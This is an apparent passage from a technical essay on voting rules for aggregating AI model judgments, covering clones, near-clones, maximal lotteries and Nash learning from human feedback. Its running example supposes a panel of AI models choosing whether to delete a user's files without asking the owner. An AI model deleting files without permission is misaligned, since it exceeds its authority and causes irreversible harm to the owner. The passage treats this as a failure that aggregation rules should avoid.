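For five models ranking 20 answers, *n* × *m*³ is 40,000, which is trivial for a computer, and the Borda count itself adds little.

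The procedure changes nothing if the profile contains no clones. It also preserves several properties of the original rule, such as treating all voters equally or always electing the Condorcet winner. But it can make an option lose because a voter ranked it higher. Suppose seven models vote on what to do about the full disk. Four rank A (ask the owner) first, then B (delete the files), then B2 (delete with the slower command). The other three rank B first, then B2, then A. The program merges B and B2, and A wins by 4 to 3. If one of the three then moves A up a place, its ranking becomes B, A, B2. B and B2 are no longer clones, so the program merges nothing, and the ordinary Borda count elects B with 10 points to A's 9.

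MacAskill and colleagues reject instant runoff for this kind of fault. In the example, changing just one of the seven ballots stops the repair from working. Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule elect A on both sets of ballots, because four of the seven models rank it first.

Some uses, such as leaderboards, need a full ranking. Composition consistency then requires the clones to stay together in the collective ranking, in the order that the rule would give them on their own. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters equally can always do this. For example, if one voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, then *a* and *b* are clones, and so are *b* and *c*. If we merge *a* and *b*, everything ties, so the rule must return exactly the four rankings that keep *a* and *b* together. If we merge *b* and *c* instead, it must return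 exactly the four that keep *b* and *c* together, but one of these is *a*, *c*, *b*, which separates *a* from *b*. The conflict comes from ties, and Berker and colleagues expect an odd number of voters to avoid it, although they leave the details to later work.

### Two ways to measure a near-clone

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two options are from being exact clones in two ways:

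- α is the share of voters who rank at least one other option between them.
- β is the average number of swaps per ballot that would bring them together, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring options. This equals the average number of options between them.

Both are zero for exact clones, and with only three options on the list they are always equal. With longer lists they can disagree. In Delemazure's example, ten voters rank 100 options:

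| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃, then the rest |
| 4 | *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, then the rest |
| 1 | *a*₁, *a*₃, then the rest, with *a*₂ last |

Only one voter separates *a*₁ from *a*₂, so α is 0.1. But that voter puts 98 options between them, so β is 9.8. Four voters separate *a*₁ from *a*₃, each with a single option, so α and β are both 0.4. *a*₁ is therefore closer to *a*₂ by the share of voters (α), but closer to *a*₃ by the number of swaps (β). If one AI model in ten ranked two supposed paraphrases at opposite ends of a long list, a developer should check whether that model had misread one of them or noticed a real difference.

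A program could try to merge near-clones as well as exact ones. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, study how hard it is to divide a whole list into groups of clones. This is easy for exact clones, but NP-hard for two natural definitions of near-clones once a group can have three members. One definition is based on how many voters rank the group together, the other on how many outsiders any voter puts inside it. A program can still try every division of a short list. The greater difficulty is that *a* may be a near-clone of *b*, and *b* of *c*, while *a* and *c* are far apart, so somebody has to choose among several possible divisions.

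### Why the protection fails

Exact clones have the same head-to-head results against every outsider, and the arguments for Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule depend on this. Near-clones can have opposite results against the same outsider if the contest is close. Three models would rather ask the owner than run the quick delete command. Suppose one of them ranks the slow command first, perhaps because the owner could still interrupt it.

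| Number of models | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | B2 |
| 1 | B2 | A | B |
| 2 | B | B2 | A |

A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats B2 by 4 to 1, and B2 beats A by 3 to 2. Without B2, every rule discussed here would elect A. With B2, instant runoff still elects A, but Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule give a tie between A and B, because A's win over B and B2's win over A are equally narrow. The Borda count elects B, with 6 points to A's 5.

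A larger majority would have prevented this. If *s* voters separate B from B2, A's margin over B2 is at most 2*s* votes smaller than its margin over B. With one such voter on a panel of five, if A beats B by 4 to 1, it must also beat B2. If A was the Condorcet winner before B2 was added, it still is, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule will elect it.

Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when two options remain can always treat near-clones just like exact ones. To do so, it would have to let a developer remove either member of the pair without affecting whether any outsider wins or whether one of the pair wins. Suppose 100 voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, another 100 rank *c*, *b*, *a*, and one ranks *a*, *c*, *b*. Only one voter in 201 ranks another option between *a* and *b*, and nobody ranks one between *b* and *c*. If the rule elects *a*, removing *a* should make *b* the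 winner, but *c* beats *b* by 101 to 100. If it elects *b* or *c*, removing the winner should make the other one win, but *a* beats either of them by 101 to 100.

Delemazure then weakens the condition so that the developer need only be able to remove *one* of the two near-clones safely. With four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule fail even this, however small α and β are, as long as they are above zero. The counterexample for instant runoff works with 45 voters:

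| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| 10 | *b* | *a* | *c* | *d* |
| 10 | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 11 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *a* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *d* | *a* | *c* |

Only the four voters in the last two rows separate *a* from *b*. With all four options on the list, *d* has the fewest first places, ten, so it drops out and its ballots go to *a*. Next *c* drops out with eleven, and its ballots also go to *a*, which beats *b* by 33 to 12.

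If *b* leaves the list, most of its ballots pass to *a*, but the two in the bottom row pass to *d*. This gives *d* twelve first places, one more than *c*, so *c* drops out instead. The eleven ballots for *c* go to *d*, which beats *a* by 23 to 22. If *a* leaves the list instead, *d* beats *b* by the same margin. So *a* wins only if its near-clone *b* is also on the list. If we add 990 voters to each of the first four rows, only four of the 4,005 voters separate *a* and *b*, and removing either option still changes the result.

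On these ballots, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule elect *a* or *b* in every case. Delemazure uses a different set of ballots for these two rules, in which *b* beats *c* but *c* beats *a*, although very few voters rank another option between *a* and *b*. On those ballots, *a* wins when all four options are listed, *c* wins if *b* is removed, and *d* wins if *a* is removed.

The results are better with three options. If there is no tie for first place, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always meet the weaker condition, and instant runoff meets it when at most a third of the voters separate the near-clones by ranking the third option between them. Instant runoff can fail the condition only if the third option is eliminated first, so at most a third of the voters rank that option first. At most another third separate the near-clones, and everyone else ranks both near-clones above the third option.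 The near-clone ranked first by more of the separating voters therefore gets at least half of the votes against the third option, so the developer can remove the other near-clone.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule also meet the weaker condition on longer lists if the number of voters is odd, a single option wins, and the *Smith set* has at most three members. The Smith set is the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it. Delemazure cites studies of real elections in which most profiles had a Condorcet winner and the rest usually had a Smith set of at most three, so the counterexamples may be rare in practice.

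### Elections, skating judges and small juries

Delemazure looked for near-clones in three collections of real rankings.

| | Scottish local elections | Figure skating | Mini-juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,070 | 48 | 2,581 |
| Voters in each | 43 to 2,905 | 7 to 9 | 5 |
| Options in each | 3 to 14 | 14 to 30 | 4 |
| Profiles with exact clones | None | 46% | 36.5% |

The Scottish figures include only voters who ranked every candidate. None of those elections had exact clones, but the closest pair had an average α of 0.24 and an average β of 0.44. When at most a fifth of the voters separated two candidates, they belonged to the same party 99.4 per cent of the time. The closest pair from different parties had an average α of 0.45. Skating judges agreed much more, and the closest pair of skaters had an average α of 0.09.

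The mini-juries come from an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and others published in 2024. In each jury, five people gave their opinions on a topic such as climate change or a universal basic income. A language model wrote four statements meant to express the group's view, the five people ranked them, and Schulze's rule combined the rankings. Exact clones were about twice as common as they would be if the rankings were random (17.3 per cent of profiles).

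Delemazure then removed options and recounted. The next table shows how often removing at least one member of a pair changed the outcome. "Near-clones" are pairs that some of the voters separated, but no more than a fifth of them. (The paper's caption calls its figures failure rates, but instant runoff scores 1 on exact clones, where it cannot fail. They must be success rates, and the percentages below are the remainder.)

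| Rule | Mini-juries, exact clones | Mini-juries, near-clones | Scottish elections, near-clones | Skating, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Ranked Pairs | 0% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| Borda count | 9% | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| Plurality | 9% | 27% | 16% | 0% |

Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs were far from immune to near-clones, but they failed about half as often as the Borda count in the mini-juries and less than half as often in the Scottish elections. Delemazure left out Schulze's rule, expecting it to behave much like Ranked Pairs.

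Some of these failures wouldn't worry a developer. If the better of two near-clones wins, removing it may let an outsider win because the other near-clone is a little worse. The weaker condition counts a failure only if the outcome changes whichever near-clone is removed. Under it, the rates in the mini-juries fall to 4 per cent for instant runoff and Ranked Pairs and 7 per cent for the Borda count. In the Scottish elections, they round to zero for instant runoff and Ranked Pairs and are 8 per cent for the Borda count.

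Oddly, though, instant runoff in the mini-juries broke the weaker condition for 5 per cent of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3 per cent of the pairs that all five separated. When two statements are that far apart, one of them is often a clear loser that is safe to remove. Delemazure concludes that the condition may be too weak to be informative.

A third measure, more relevant to developers, is how often removing a losing statement could change the winner. This was the case in 22 per cent of the mini-juries under the Borda count, 10 per cent under instant runoff and 5 per cent under Ranked Pairs.

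The mini-juries are the closest match to a small AI panel. Each had five voters and four options, and a language model wrote all the options from the same material, much as a developer might ask one model for several plans. For these juries, the near-clones in the table are pairs of options that exactly one of the five voters separated, as in the example where one model preferred the slow delete command. The 9 per cent failure rate for exact clones is the best available estimate of how often the Borda count's basic fault would affect such a panel, although it comes from removing options, not from deliberately adding copies.

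The voters are a weaker match for AI models, because they were people with different opinions on political questions. AI models that judge answers by a shared standard may agree more, as skating judges do. In the skating data there was usually a clear winner, and removing a near-clone never changed the result under any of the four rules. That is reassuring, but it comes from only 48 pairs. A panel of models is probably more like the skating judges when it ranks answers to arithmetic problems, and more like the mini-juries when it decides whether to delete someone's files without asking.

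### The price of leaving the Borda count

Computing time is a minor concern. The Borda count needs one pass through the ballots. Schulze's algorithm for his rule has a running time that grows with the cube of the number of options, so it takes about a thousand steps for ten options once the program has counted the head-to-head contests. He reports that more than 200 organisations, with over four million members between them, use the rule.

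Ranked Pairs is just as practical if one voter's ballot breaks the ties. Without such a voter, finding every option that could win under some way of breaking ties is NP-hard. Ties are hard to avoid on a small panel. With five models and four options, there are six pairwise contests but only three possible splits (3 to 2, 4 to 1 or 5 to 0), so some majorities must be the same size. The developer then has to give one model extra power or accept several winners. Berker and colleagues discuss a compromise in which an option wins if it would win with at least one of the voters as the tie-breaker. This treats the voters equally and keeps independence of clones, but it gives up composition consistency.

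Instant runoff needs full rankings, while Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule need only the head-to-head counts that the Borda count uses. Developers could therefore apply those two rules to leaderboard battles or annotators' judgments between pairs, if every pair of options has been compared often enough. None of the three rules gives each option the kind of score that a reward model has to supply.

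Options that aren't clones can still distort the result. *Split Cycle* (2020), by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, shows that Schulze's rule is not "immune to spoilers". Under it, option A can win until option B is added and then lose to option C, even though a majority prefers A to B.

Replacing the Borda count with a clone-proof rule seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least on multiple-choice tests, where Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between Ranked Pairs and the Borda count. The larger loss is the Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable options. All three clone-proof rules select asking the owner whenever three of the five models rank it first. They do so even if the third action is cheaper storage, and in that case the Borda count's choice is easier to defend.

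## Choosing by lottery instead of by score

When majority preferences form a cycle, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule still pick a winner. Another approach is to give each option a probability and draw one at random. This suits language models, which already draw their answers from a probability distribution. Some methods train a model toward such a distribution without fitting a score.

### Majority margins and maximal lotteries

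The *majority margin* M(*x*, *y*) is the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A *lottery* *p* gives each option a probability, and it is a *maximal lottery* if, for every option *y*,

Σ over options *x* of *p*(*x*) × M(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.

On average, an option drawn from *p* then does at least as well as any option *y*, and therefore at least as well as an option drawn from any other lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

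Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer *a* to *b*, 60 per cent prefer *b* to *c*, and 60 per cent prefer *c* to *a*. Every winning margin is 0.2. Against *a*, the sum is 0.2 × (*p*(*c*) − *p*(*b*)), so *c* must be at least as likely as *b*. Likewise, *a* must be at least as likely as *c*, and *b* at least as likely as *a*. All three conditions hold only if each option has a probability of one third.

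In a three-way cycle with unequal margins, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the opening example with 23 voters, C beats A by seven votes, B beats C by three and A beats B by one. The lottery therefore chooses B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11, so the Borda winner, C, is the least likely to be chosen.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with probability 1. In the reward-model version of the disk example, asking the owner beats each of the other two plans by 60 to 40. A lottery that picks asking with probability *p* therefore loses to always asking by an average margin of 0.2 × (1 − *p*), unless *p* = 1.

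A maximal lottery always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game where each player names an option and scores the margin by which voters prefer it to the other player's. Equilibrium ratings of AI models are based on the same kind of game, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) discusses using maximal lotteries to rate models. A linear program finds a maximal lottery quickly. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the maximal lottery is unique if the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks options as tied.

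### Exact clones

In the 12-voter profile used to compare clone-proof rules, the maximal lottery over *a*₁, *b* and *c* selects them with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding the clone *a*₂, which nine of the twelve voters prefer to *a*₁, shifts all of *a*₁'s probability to *a*₂ and leaves the probabilities of *b* and *c* unchanged.

This works in general because we can divide the original's probability among the clones using a maximal lottery over the clones alone. Every outside option has the same margin against each clone, so the new lottery's expected margin against outside options is unchanged. Against any clone, the outside options contribute the same amount as before, and the clones contribute at least zero. The new lottery is therefore maximal. The reverse also holds, so adding clones never gives the group a total probability that it could not have had without them.

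Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that maximal lotteries are composition-consistent and also share a property with the Borda count. If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method with both properties. A rule that doesn't use chance can have both only if it leaves many ties. This partly reconciles Borda with Condorcet, since maximal lotteries also always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one.

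### Training a model by self-play

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the game into a training method. A *preference model* takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle, because it never has to place answers on one scale. The language model then learns to write answers that win as often as possible against the toughest opponent:

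choose the model π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of the chance that π's answer beats π′'s.

An answer's chance of winning is one half plus half its margin. Maximising the worst-case chance is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case margin, and for a single prompt the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and show that it still holds if indifferent people choose at random.

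Nobody can list all possible opponents, so the model is trained against itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a version called self-play preference optimization, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others, and a standard reinforcement learning step makes higher-reward answers more likely. The process repeats with the updated model.

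That reward is a Borda score, but the answers being compared change as the model learns. Suppose the model starts by recommending a bigger disk 60 per cent of the time, enough to give deleting the files a higher reward than asking the owner. The bigger disk gets the lowest reward, so the model recommends it less often. Once it makes up less than half of the answers, asking gets a higher reward than deleting. A reward model trained on the original answers would have continued to rank deleting first.

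When preferences form a cycle, a model that plays only against its current version can keep moving around the cycle without settling. Self-play preference optimization addresses this by using an equal mixture of all the versions produced during training. Munos and colleagues instead have the model play against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that the latest version converges, at least when the method can set each answer's probability separately, but the target includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

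### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which they asked for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters, then trained one copy with a reward model and another by self-play.

| Simulated voters | Reward training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prefer blue to red, 2 prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
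| 3 rank blue, red, green; 2 rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| Equal cycle of three colours | One colour (green in the run shown) | About a third each |

The second row has the same ballots as the server example, where blue stands for asking the owner, red for deleting the files and green for the slower command. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present green as an irrelevant alternative, but every voter ranks it directly below red, so it is also a clone. The experiment shows that the clone failure occurs in a trained language model and that self-play avoids it.

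Removing a third option can still change a maximal lottery a lot if that option had some chance of being chosen. Removing C from the 23-voter list, for example, raises A's chance from 27 to 100 per cent. The lottery stays maximal if the removed option had zero probability.

The test was also easy. The answers were single words, and the self-play model received the voters' exact win rates from a table instead of estimates from a learned preference model. One tenth of each training batch was an even sample of the three colours, which kept the model from forgetting any of them. Real answers can be worded in many ways, so a preference model would have to estimate win rates for pairs that nobody has compared.

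### Near-clones

Halpern and colleagues correctly state that near-clones can change a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Their statement covers two different kinds of change.

In the equal cycle, *a*, *b* and *c* each have a probability of one third. Suppose we add *a*₂, which has the same results as *a* against *b* and *c* and beats *a* by 50.1 to 49.9 per cent. The lottery then gives *a*₂ one third and *a* nothing, so the pair's total is still one third. A majority of 50.0001 per cent would have the same effect, so *a* can lose all its probability to a near-duplicate, however similar the two are.

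The pair's total probability can change if the copy's results against the other options also differ from the original's. Suppose 51 per cent prefer *a*₂ to *a*, 61 per cent prefer *a*₂ to *b*, and 61 per cent prefer *c* to *a*₂. The pair's total then falls from 33.3 to 31.3 per cent, and *a*₂ receives all of that 31.3 per cent. As the copy's results approach the original's, the change in the total approaches zero.

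That is true whenever the original lottery is unique. Brandl and colleagues show that maximal lotteries are continuous in a limited sense. As margins approach some final values, the lotteries can approach only lotteries that are maximal for those values. In the limit, where *a*₂ is an exact duplicate of *a*, every maximal lottery gives the pair the probability that *a* had alone. The pair's total probability must therefore approach that value as *a*₂ gets closer to being an exact duplicate.

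If the original maximal lottery is not unique, adding a near-copy of an option can make the total probability of the option and its copy jump. Suppose voters split evenly between *a* and *b*. Every lottery over the two is then maximal, including one that always picks *b*. If a copy *a*₂ is added that beats both by 50.1% to 49.9%, it wins with certainty. The total probability of *a* and *a*₂ can therefore go from zero to one, however similar the copy is to *a*.

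Large datasets rarely produce exact ties, but close contests are common, and a unique lottery does not guarantee that near-duplicates of any particular closeness will leave the result unchanged. In the five-model example where one model ranked the slow delete command first, asking the owner (A) beats the original delete command (B) by one vote, B beats the slow command (B2) by three, and B2 beats A by one. Without B2, the lottery is unique and the system always asks the owner. With B2, the system asks with a probability of 60 per cent and uses each delete command with a probability of 20 per cent. Deletion therefore gains a 40 per cent chance because a single model ranked asking between the two delete commands.

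A system's behaviour depends on the total probability of all the answers that do the same thing. Raising the chance of deletion from zero to 40 per cent affects the owner, but moving all the probability from one delete command to an equivalent one does not. The robustness condition for reward models, which limits the change in every answer's score, would be too strict here because it would count a harmless change of wording as a failure. A developer should instead group the answers by what they do and check each group's total. Commands that differ in something important, such as whether the system makes a backup first, belong in different groups.

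### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two approaches by how well the chosen answers serve people on average. They assume that each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(η × (value of *x* − value of *y*)), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. A method's *distortion* is the highest possible average value divided by the average value of its choice, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

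For maximal lotteries, the distortion is exactly

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

and for the Borda count it is at most the square of this.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda count, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda count's true figure lies between the last two columns. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with three or more answers, it is always worse than the lottery's, and at least about twice as bad when η is large.

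No method can beat the lottery's figure if each person makes only one comparison. With η = 5, suppose about 5 per cent of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.02. Every comparison then comes out even, so no method can identify the best answer from the data, although its average value is 2.5 times that of the others. The 5 per cent are in a similar position to the students who needed the Pell Grant.

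The difference grows when training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and copies can cause it. The example below, with η = 10, is a smaller version of one by Gölz and colleagues.

| Share of people | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People choose *a* over *b* 72 per cent of the time, and *a* has about ten times the average value. Both nearly always lose to *c*, but *b* wins 1 per cent of its comparisons with *c* and *a* wins only half a per cent. If the list contains 100 copies of *c*, *b* has a higher average win rate than *a*, so a reward model scores *b* higher. This does no harm if the trained model answers *c*. But if the original model almost never writes *c* and training must keep the model close to the original, only *a* and *b* are realistic answers, and reward training leads the model to answer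 *b*.

Nash learning compares *a* with *b* directly and picks *a*. Its worst-case figure stays the same under such a limit, while reward training's can grow exponentially with η. The example relies on annotators comparing answers very different from those the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be when annotators compare answers like the model's own. These figures also describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value ordinary training loses.

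### Random actions

A lottery that gives good results on average can still delete someone's files on an unlucky draw. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial for choosing a president, but think them reasonable for frequent, minor choices such as where coworkers have lunch. Luck evens out over many lunches, but deleting a file is permanent. If the system made a new draw each time the disk filled up, a 40 per cent chance of deletion in each draw would mean a 92 per cent chance of at least one deletion in five draws.

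The lottery has to mix options only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with 50. A short list of distinct actions therefore seldom needs a random choice. When the lottery mixes actions with very different consequences, a developer could treat that as a sign of disagreement and ask a person to choose.

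### The penalty for moving away from the original model

In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as reward training does. Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. Each answer's final probability is proportional to

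(its probability before training) × exp(W(*y*) / τ),

where W(*y*) is its average win rate against the finished model's own answers and τ is the strength of the penalty.

This can be far from the maximal lottery. Suppose the original model deletes the files 90 per cent of the time and asks the owner 10 per cent, while 60 per cent of people prefer asking. Under the maximal lottery, the model would always ask. The trained model asks only 23 per cent of the time with τ = 0.1, and 94 per cent with τ = 0.02.

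The penalty also removes the sudden shift between near-clones. With τ = 0.1, a 50.1 per cent majority for *a*₂ over *a* makes *a*₂ at most about 1 per cent more likely, relative to *a*, than before training. But because exact copies have the same win rate, a group's final share now depends on how much probability the original model gave the whole group. A new paraphrase gives its plan an advantage if it takes probability from different plans, but not if it takes probability from other wordings of the same plan.

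### Explaining the result

Someone who questions a Borda result can check it by adding up the points. A maximal lottery is harder to justify, because in a cycle an option's chance depends on a contest between other options. With the 23 voters, B has a 64 per cent chance of being chosen mainly because C beats A so heavily.

Under this lottery, a voter can raise an option's chance of winning by ranking it lower, which a developer would find hard to defend to that voter. Suppose one of the voters who ranked the options C, A, B moves C down to second place. C's margin over A shrinks from seven votes to five. The lottery then gives B a 5/9 chance, A 3/9 and C 1/9, so C's chance has risen from 9 to 11 per cent.
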